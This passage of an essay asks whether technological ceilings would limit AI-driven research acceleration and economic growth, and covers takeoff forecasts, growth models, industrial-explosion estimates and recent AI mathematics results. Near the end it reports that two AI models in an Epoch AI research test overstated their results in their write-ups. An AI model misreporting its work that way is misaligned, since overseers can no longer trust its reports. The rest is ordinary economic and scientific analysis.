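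Forecasts of the speed of takeoff assume that software can improve by some minimum amount. Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration requires software to improve by a factor of at least 360, so it would be impossible if the ceiling were only 100 times the current level. It could happen with a ceiling of 1,000 times the current level, but only if the ceiling had little effect until AI was very close to it.

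Davidson and Houlden's forecast of how large an explosion might be is even more sensitive to a ceiling. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If a tenfold gain counts as a year of progress, compressing more than three years of progress into one requires software to have at least three orders of magnitude of improvement left, and compressing more than ten years requires at least ten. Davidson and Houlden give these outcomes probabilities of about 60% and 20%. Both probabilities would fall to zero if software had only two orders of magnitude left. If it had six left, only the 20% would have to fall to zero.

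Davidson has said it is fair to argue that their simulations should have used a much wider range for the limits, and that this would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Also extending the range further downwards would make it more likely that an explosion ends early. The overall effect on the forecast depends on which end of the range widens more.

A near ceiling would affect forecasts even without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute could grow ten-billionfold over the next decade if recent trends continue, with software efficiency tripling every year. At that pace, software would reach a ceiling of a thousand times today's efficiency in about six years, and one 13 orders of magnitude above today's in 27 years. Better chips and more investment could still increase effective compute after software stopped improving, but by about fourfold a year instead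 of tenfold.

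## What a ceiling would do to economic growth

Faster research doesn't make people richer until companies build and sell what researchers invent. A technological ceiling would end growth from new ideas, but an economy could still grow by adding workers and machines.

### A higher level or faster growth

Economists distinguish a one-off rise in the level of output from a lasting rise in its growth rate. If an invention makes every worker 20% more productive, the economy grows faster while firms adopt it. Growth then returns to its old rate, and output stays 20% higher than it would otherwise have been.

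The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to argue against optimistic forecasts. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, and nothing after that.

If all growth came from better technology, a ceiling would limit AI to a one-off gain of this kind. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and can only double before it reaches the ceiling. Reaching it would take about 70 years without AI, or about seven if AI made progress ten times as fast, and growth would then stop. If technology could improve tenfold instead, reaching the ceiling would take about 230 years without AI and 23 with it.

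| Years from now | Twofold ceiling, normal speed | Twofold ceiling, ten times the speed | Tenfold ceiling, normal speed | Tenfold ceiling, ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.07 | 2 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.26 | 2 | 1.26 | 10 |
| 70 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 230 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

With the twofold ceiling, AI makes no difference to output after year 70, but it would still matter a great deal to people alive today, who would reach the ceiling 63 years sooner. The two AI columns are identical for the first seven years, so no one could tell from a boom of 10% a year how long it could last.

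### Growth without new inventions

At present, adding machines raises output less and less, because there aren't enough people to use them. A carpenter with one good saw gains little from a second. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, this limit would disappear, and twice as many machines would produce twice as much. The growth rate would then be:

growth = s/v − δ

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, v is the value of the capital stock in years of output, and δ is the share of that stock that wears out each year. Suppose capital is worth three years' output and 5% of it wears out annually. If people save 25% of output, new machines add 8.3% to the stock each year. Subtracting the 5% that wears out leaves growth of 3.3%. If they save 40%, the economy grows by 8.3% a year. If they save 15%, new machines only replace those that wear out,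 and the economy doesn't grow.

A technological ceiling wouldn't stop this growth, because it can continue without new inventions, but technology still affects its speed. If a better design let every machine produce twice as much, capital would be worth only a year and a half of output. At a saving rate of 25%, growth would then rise from 3.3% to 11.7% a year and stay there until resources ran short. Doubling technology can only double output in the table above, but in a fully automated economy it would also raise the growth rate.

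However, full automation is itself a technological achievement. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data gradually lets machines take over more tasks. Accumulating only data or only machines produces limited growth, but together they reinforce each other, and output becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy could do that, because the model leaves out physical limits, but it shows why the extent of automation matters so much. If a ceiling kept robots from ever learning to wire a house or repair a pump, the shortage of workers would continue to hold back growth.

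### How fast machines could multiply

Some researchers expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year using 2017 production methods.

The estimate relies on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Machine makers buy steel, for example, and steelmakers buy ore and electricity. Other official data show what equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. From these data, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything it made.

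Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, then adds costs and delays one at a time. The table converts the series' growth rates into doubling times. "Emergency running" means plants operate day and night, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance.

| Assumption added at each step | Doubling time with plants run as now | Doubling time with emergency running |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and all output is reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
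| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Even the slowest of these rates is far above the 8.3% in the earlier example, partly because people in that example consume most of what the economy makes. If they reinvested everything, the simple formula would give growth of 28% a year. Binder's economy grows about twice as fast as that because it concentrates on construction, machinery and metals, and makes nothing for consumers.

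Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time with plants run as they are now would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1 years.

The explosion would start slowly, because today's economy has few capable robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

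Raw materials would slow growth somewhat. Making enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time under emergency running from about 11 months to 18. Copper ore would also get poorer, so in an economy ten times larger, each tonne of copper would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, however.

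These figures are less certain than the precision of the tables suggests. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of battery storage isn't enough for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed. Another reader thought advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and take years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but had not studied the problem in detail. A chip shortage could still limit growth if nothing can replace the chips.

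Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. After a slow start, an economy growing at this pace would take another five and a half years to reach that level.

Resources would eventually stop the expansion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans, or an equal area of desert, could supply a hundred times the energy people use now. With today's panels, this would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the amount in all known and estimated deposits of usable ore. If energy use grew in step with output and output doubled every 20 months, the world would need that much energy in about 11 years.

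Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size, weights goods by their prices, so it can grow at a different rate from physical output. American farming employed a large share of the workforce in 1900 and now makes up less than 1% of GDP, although farmers produce far more food. If machines made manufactured goods almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever remained scarce. Factories could then multiply every year or two while measured GDP grew much more slowly, so Binder doesn't convert the estimates into GDP.

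### Spreading existing technology

Poorer countries can also grow under a ceiling, by adopting what richer countries already use. The average American income is roughly three and a half times the world average. If invention stopped tomorrow and the world average rose to today's American level over 30 years, average world income would grow by about 4.3% a year, twice the long-run American rate.

But poor countries have had access to most of this technology for decades. Sub-Saharan Africa is 3.4% poorer than it was ten years ago, according to The Korea Times. AI could provide cheap advice on medicine, farming and engineering in places with few experts, but that advice is worth less where there is no reliable electricity or nobody will lend money to build a factory.

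### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate invention as well as production. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, starting soon after AI systems together match the world's human researchers.

Their forecast uses the standard equation for the growth of ideas, with λ (duplication) at 0.75 and β (fishing out) at 2.4. On the normal path, research effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. The extra research needed to go ten times as fast comes in two parts:

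1. Raising the speed tenfold at once takes about 21.5 times as much research, because of the duplication.
2. Keeping it there for a decade takes growth in research of 40% a year, because ideas get harder to find. That is a 29-fold increase over ten years.

Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 620, so research effort would have to roughly double every year. In the forecast's conservative case, research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-millionfold in a decade. Technology then improves about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of normal progress.

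The equation puts no upper limit on technology. But growth of 1.25% a year multiplies technology by about 3.5 over a century, so the forecast can come true only if at least that much improvement remains. The next table shows how much normal progress would fit below other ceilings.

| Ceiling, relative to today's technology | Years of normal progress available |
|---|---|
| 1.18 times (Huebner's estimate) | 13 |
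| 2 times | 55 |
| 3.5 times | 100 |
| 10 times | 184 |
| 50 times | 313 |

If productivity could only double from today's level, a century of progress in a decade would be impossible no matter how many AI researchers there were, while a tenfold limit would allow that century but not the 300 years of progress in the conservative case. The growth needed in either case is tiny compared with how much computing could improve before reaching physical limits, but physical room for improvement in one technology doesn't translate directly into productivity across the economy.

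The need for experiments is a more immediate problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for it with a formula that weights thinking at 70% of research and physical work and equipment at 30%. They conclude that AI research might then have to increase 10,000-fold rather than about 1,000-fold, which is still far below the ten-millionfold increase they expect.

Their formula assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. With the number of laboratories fixed, ten million times as much thinking would be worth about 80,000 times as much research. If thinking were a poorer substitute for experiments (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the same increase in thinking would be worth only 3.3 times as much research. A 600-fold increase in research would then require 180 times as many laboratories and experiments within the decade, or a doubling every 16 months. That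 is close to Binder's fastest rates, so in this case a century of progress in a decade would depend on an industrial explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could learn much more from each experiment by devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing and analysing it. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could also raise the average rate of progress even if other fields made none.

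The argument about averages is stronger for knowledge than for living standards. For someone with cancer, fast progress in mathematics doesn't make up for slow progress in medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that when a sector's productivity rises sharply, its share of the economy can shrink, which limits its effect on total output.

They also tried a model in which extra researchers working at the same time soon have almost nothing useful to do. With ten million times as much research, technology in that model grows by 19.6% a year, still more than ten times the normal rate, but only if ideas don't get harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear once the model includes that effect.

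### What else could hold growth back

Forecasters disagree widely about how much AI will raise economic growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that economists and people in the AI industry remained far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists AI insiders' growth predictions of 10 to 15% a year, 30% a year and even a doubling every year.

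The economists Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.5% a year would almost double output in 15 years, while the usual 2% would raise it by about a third. So even this sceptical forecast is hard to reconcile with a ceiling 18% above today's technology, unless the number of machines grows or poorer methods improve to match the best.

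Economists are cautious mainly because production depends on many tasks that can't replace one another. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links". A restaurant with a robot chef and nobody to clear the tables can't serve many more meals. In the paper's simulation, automation accelerates growth, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been at a constant growth rate.

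Their simulation then follows three possible paths. In the first, machines take over every task and income becomes infinite. In the second, people always do a few tasks, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the third, machines earn a constant share of income. Output per person looks very similar on all three paths for 75 years, so decades of data might not show whether there was a permanent bottleneck ahead.

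Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines had taken over in the past. They also base the simulation on the historical record of automation, so growth will accelerate sooner than they predict if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

Binder expects bottlenecks of this kind to matter less, because workers can change jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had disappeared could do that task, and output could grow 20-fold before the shortage returned. This assumes they could learn it. A laid-off driver could probably clear tables, but might need ten years of training to perform surgery.

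Regulation could also slow growth. Binder argues that it is unlikely to stop an industrial explosion everywhere, because a country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than one that banned them. This argument is stronger for factories, which a company can build abroad, than for medicines, which need approval wherever patients live. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) treats regulation and production bottlenecks as separate objections to explosive growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* lists limits to automation separately from diminishing returns to research. If regulation or incomplete automation slowed growth, that would not imply that useful ideas were running out.

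In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. A hospital may have to retrain its staff, change its records and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can use a system that already works. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety is critical.

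Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They object to ending the discussion there, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, the delay is partly a choice. Vinding's model, in which thinking is one bottleneck among many, leads to a similar forecast but puts more weight on physical tools, which reform alone cannot speed up.

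### Telling a bottleneck from a ceiling

A bottleneck and a ceiling can both slow growth after years of heavy investment in AI, but they affect prices differently. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's formal definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it. So if nobody can supply more of the task, its value should keep rising.

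Land provides a historical example. Before coal, people depended on land for firewood and animal feed as well as food. Population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly from 1750, yet according to *Explosive growth from substitution*, rents stayed nearly flat. That growth should have made land scarcer and raised rents sharply, so land must have become less of a bottleneck. Steam power and coal are the obvious explanation.

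The same reasoning would apply to AI. Suppose the number of new medicines stops rising even though AI proposes thousands of candidates. If testing is the bottleneck, companies will compete for places in trials, and doubling the number of trials will produce many more good medicines. If medicine has reached a ceiling, the extra trials will mostly find drugs no better than existing ones, and companies will lose interest in running more trials.

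| What to look at | Bottleneck | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the scarcest input, or the wait for it | Rises | Steady or falling |
| Promising ideas waiting for a test | Pile up | Run out |
| Effect of adding more of the scarce input | Progress speeds up | Little changes |
| Gap between the best methods and those most firms use | Stays wide | Closes as firms catch up |

Comparing countries would also help tell a bottleneck from a ceiling. If one country approved trials in half the time and its drug companies soon pulled ahead, the old rules were a bottleneck. If they produced nothing better, that would point towards a ceiling, though a small country might lack the money or patients to benefit from the change.

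Prices can't always be used to tell a technological ceiling from a shortage. Nobody pays a market price for a regulator's attention, for example, so waiting times may be the only evidence that it is scarce. An economic limit, where useful ideas remain but testing them costs too much, also looks like a mixture of a ceiling and a shortage. If experiments became cheaper, however, the results would show that useful ideas remained.

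Growth could also slow for lack of people. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson predicts that falling birth rates will shrink the world's population and economy, and that innovation will "grind to a halt" after the equivalent of another 60 to 90 years of progress at past rates. Plenty of ideas could still be undiscovered at that point, and Hanson thinks sufficiently cheap human-level AI would let innovation continue.

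A ceiling could also make a bottleneck permanent. Coal relieved the shortage of land because there was a better source of energy to find. At a technological ceiling, people couldn't invent a substitute for a scarce metal or a way around a slow process. The metal's price would keep rising, but the underlying problem would be a lack of new ideas, so a rising price alone doesn't rule out a ceiling.

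AI's small effect on measured output so far seems to result more from slow adoption than from a ceiling. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, attributes this small effect to companies using AI to cut costs instead of building new things. AI systems have kept improving quickly, so the gap between what they can do and what most companies do with them is probably widening. If AI reached a ceiling, companies would eventually catch up and the gap would close.

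## What research done by AI shows about the opportunities left

AI systems have now done enough research of their own to provide evidence about how much is left to discover. Their successes are more informative than their failures. An AI discovery in a field where people had been stuck for decades shows that there was still something to find, while a failure could mean either that nothing is left or that the AI isn't a good enough researcher.

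### Old problems that AI solved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups, all produced by one unreleased model. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the manuscripts solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by Proof of Atlas. The following month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

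Most of the October results took little work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Nearly all of the results came from one AI agent responding to one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. AI could therefore easily solve many problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

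The model tried about 4,000 problems and solved roughly 9% of them, if each group of manuscripts counts as one success. The number of attempts is useful to know because METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes. But 9% isn't the share of mathematics that AI can solve, because the 4,000 problems were chosen by someone and the model might have solved some of the others with more computing time.

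An earlier result shows that a solution can go unfound even when the tools for finding it are decades old. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a better one using algebraic number theory, which few people would have thought to apply to the problem. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who said a human would have needed serious time to spend on the problem, a willingness to assume Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving the grid into more complicated number systems, and knowledge of a specialised theory about them. Few people met all four conditions. The growing burden of knowledge would produce many more problems that few people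 are equipped to solve, and AI is well suited to solving them.

Other results used less obvious tools. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of Valiant's 1979 hypothesis that some formulas are easy to define but impossible to calculate efficiently using arithmetic. In *Approaching super-intelligence*, the AI entrepreneur Amnon Shashua told Globes that a human mathematician would never have thought of using the tools Claude chose. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that many of the November results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers. If so, AI was creating opportunities as well as using up old ones, because later discoveries can build on a new framework.

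AI might still exhaust the supply of good questions. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that important conjectures are limited and that mathematicians slowly produce new ones as they struggle with the existing ones. If AI removes the struggle, fewer new questions may appear. According to thezvi, nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at proposing conjectures, though that may not take much longer. If AI never gets good at it, the pace at which people ask questions could become a bottleneck that slows mathematics, even though plenty of it would remain unknown.

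### A proved ceiling on matrix multiplication

Some of the new results prove that a ceiling exists. The most striking concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers that AI models spend much of their computing time multiplying. The textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, so doubling n takes about eight times as many steps.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and researchers have looked for lower exponents ever since. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. Many researchers hoped the lowest possible exponent would be exactly 2, as Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes. The table shows what each exponent would mean for matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

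| Exponent | Status | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Textbook method | 1,000,000 trillion |
| 2.81 | Strassen's method, 1969 | 70,000 trillion |
| 2.37 | Record before October 2026 | 170 trillion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's method, October 2026 | 32 trillion |
| 2 | What many had hoped for | 1 trillion |

In one step, OpenAI's model lowered the record exponent for matrix multiplication by more than 20 times as much as researchers had in the previous 34 years. Between 1990 and 2024 the record fell only from 2.376 to 2.371, and people could reasonably have concluded that the ceiling was at about 2.37. Researchers were also running out of improvements to their main technique, the laser method. The model started from ways of multiplying polynomials instead. Outside researchers soon found a simpler proof, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit procedure for doing the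 multiplication.

In October, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that the new method has a limit too, since its ingredients can't produce an exponent below 2.25. That left open whether a different method could do better, as the polynomial method had done better than the laser method. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that none can, because the exponent is exactly 2.25.

According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof shows that any exact method of multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even without counting additions and subtractions. The proof works by contradiction, since a faster method would make it possible to check many separate lists for repeated entries with a smaller circuit than that task requires. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental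 Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the exponent of 2.25 than that anyone could prove one above 2.

Even a thousand times as many researchers therefore couldn't lower the exponent further. But the ceiling applies only to exact multiplication of square matrices that could contain any numbers. Engineers can often accept an approximate answer or use matrices that are mostly zeros. The shape of the matrices also matters. When multiplying a square matrix with a million rows by a matrix with a million rows but only a thousand columns, the new method already comes close to the natural minimum, in which the work grows only as fast as the number of entries.

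The bound is also weak for small matrices. It requires at least 12 multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices, while the best method Kasanmascheff mentions uses 48. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found that method in 2025. The bound limits only the number of steps, so chips could still perform each step faster or with less energy. AI developers could also design models that need fewer matrix multiplications.

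### Limits on approximate answers

The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October, implies ceilings for a large family of problems. It concerns problems like setting a room full of clocks to satisfy a long list of rules, each fixing the difference between the times on two clocks. Some rules conflict, but one setting of the clocks would satisfy 99% of the rules. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even finding a setting that satisfies 1% is NP-hard if the clocks have enough positions.

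An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also efficiently solve every other problem whose answers are easy to check. Computer scientists call that possibility P = NP, and most think it is false. The Unique Games Conjecture matters because many practical problems involve satisfying as many rules as possible, such as wedding guests' seating preferences. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), a proof of the conjecture would establish the best efficient method for every problem of this type.

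For example, suppose an organiser wants to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A standard method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The proof implies that no efficient method can guarantee 88% unless P = NP.

This ceiling is real, but it limits very little. A perfect method could produce at most 1.14 times as many separated pairs as the standard guarantee. The limit applies to the hardest cases, and programs often do much better than their guarantee on the problems companies have. An organiser can also pay for a longer search. The conjecture doesn't limit medicines, materials or engines, except where designing them depends on solving the hardest versions of these problems.

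AI has also shown that a limit researchers widely believed in doesn't exist. In the problem 3-SAT, one must choose true or false for each of n statements to satisfy a list of conditions. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. In October an OpenAI model disproved this with a method that takes roughly e^(n/√log n) steps, according to *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026).

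The experts had therefore been too optimistic about matrix multiplication and too pessimistic about 3-SAT. Their opinions about ceilings in less exact fields, where claims can't be proved, deserve at least as much caution. But the new 3-SAT method is impractical, because its formula, taken literally, gives about 10^165 steps for a thousand statements, far too many for any computer.

### How much the results are worth

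Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to emerge once mathematicians understand the ideas. Willems predicted that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would change little, and nothing has contradicted him so far. Proofs can show that a field still has discoveries left to make, but that doesn't mean those discoveries would have economic value.

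Work on the Fourier transform shows how much breakthroughs can vary in value. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it in mobile phones, medical scanners and radar. For 60 years the best method took about n log n steps for a signal with n measurements. In October, OpenAI's model reduced the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a million measurements, that saves less than one step in a trillion.

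Seven weeks later, OpenAI published a method that takes about n√log n steps, and proved that no better one exists within a standard model of such calculations. For a million measurements, it could take about 4.5 times fewer steps, although constant factors could cancel the gain on real machines. A list of discoveries would count the October and November methods equally, as one breakthrough each, and Huebner's count of inventions has the same weakness.

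People may also overlook valuable results. While reading OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that one step settled a different question, open since the early 1970s. According to their analysis, the number of components a circuit needs to check a list for repeats grows faster than the length of the list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI hadn't presented this as a discovery, and that Zamir wasn't sure anyone there had noticed it. If AI writes proofs faster than people can read them, the number of headline results may understate how much it has found.

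### Sciences that need experiments

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. In most sciences, somebody has to test an idea to find out whether it is right. Defector points out that physicists need experiments to decide between theories that are all possible on paper. It also reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, which would still have needed testing.

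If AI proposes ideas faster than laboratories can test them, the resulting backlog is a sign of a bottleneck rather than a ceiling. Suppose a laboratory's researchers used to propose 10 hypotheses a month and test them all. If AI helps them propose 12 but their equipment can still test only 10, they will have 24 untested hypotheses after a year. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

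A backlog of untested hypotheses can't show by itself whether they are any good. AI can generate hypotheses endlessly, so the backlog could grow even in a field with little left to discover. A better measure would be the success rate of the hypotheses that laboratories test. If that rate is as high as it was before AI, good ideas aren't running out. If it falls as the backlog grows, either the field is running short of good ideas or AI is adding bad ones.

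In medicine, Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* describes two AI assistants, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. Their developers think they could help find new uses for approved drugs. Two thousand drugs and five thousand diseases would make ten million pairs, far more than anyone could test on patients. An assistant that picked out the hundred most promising pairs would be valuable even if it never invented a new molecule.

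A promising pair must still be tested in patients. Late-stage trials take years, so we can't yet know whether a drug that AI proposed in 2026 works for large numbers of patients. Early success rates will also be hard to interpret. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials eventually wins approval. If AI made no difference, a company that put 20 AI-designed drugs into trials would get two approvals on average. But it would have about a one-in-eight chance of getting four or more, so even an apparent doubling of the success rate could be luck.

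Materials science has a similar gap between finding candidate materials and having useful ones. Kohli's essay on work at Google DeepMind, *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, presents the company's GNoME system as a breakthrough. GNoME predicts which crystals would be stable, but a stable crystal isn't necessarily useful. A new battery material, for example, also has to store enough energy, survive years of charging and be cheap to make. The number of stable crystals GNoME predicts is therefore a poor measure of how much batteries could improve.

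The most widely discussed evidence that AI had already increased materials discovery turned out to be unreliable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, posted a study that appeared to show large gains at a company's laboratory. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Estimates that rely on the study have lost their support, but its withdrawal doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

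### How inventive AI is

When AI fails to discover something, it is usually hard to know whether there was anything to discover. Epoch AI avoided this problem by giving models a task that people had already solved. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a model must invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The human researchers' technique has an AI teach itself using its earlier mistakes.

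GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a technique that people had invented, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. A lack of possible improvements can't explain the shortfall, because a better technique already existed. If people had never invented it, someone might have taken the models' poor results as a sign that little improvement was left.

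The test covered only one technique, so the percentages could be quite different for another. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human technique, so their results are less informative.

Earlier evidence from a public competition also suggested that AI's contributions to AI research were modest. Participants compete to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. METR (2026) found in April that four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited an AI agent alongside a person, and judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. For example, one agent improved how the program accessed a chip's memory. Such improvements are useful, but people had made the larger changes to the model's design earlier in the competition. The easiest large gains may have come first, so the records don't show whether the agents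 lacked inventiveness or had few large improvements left to find.
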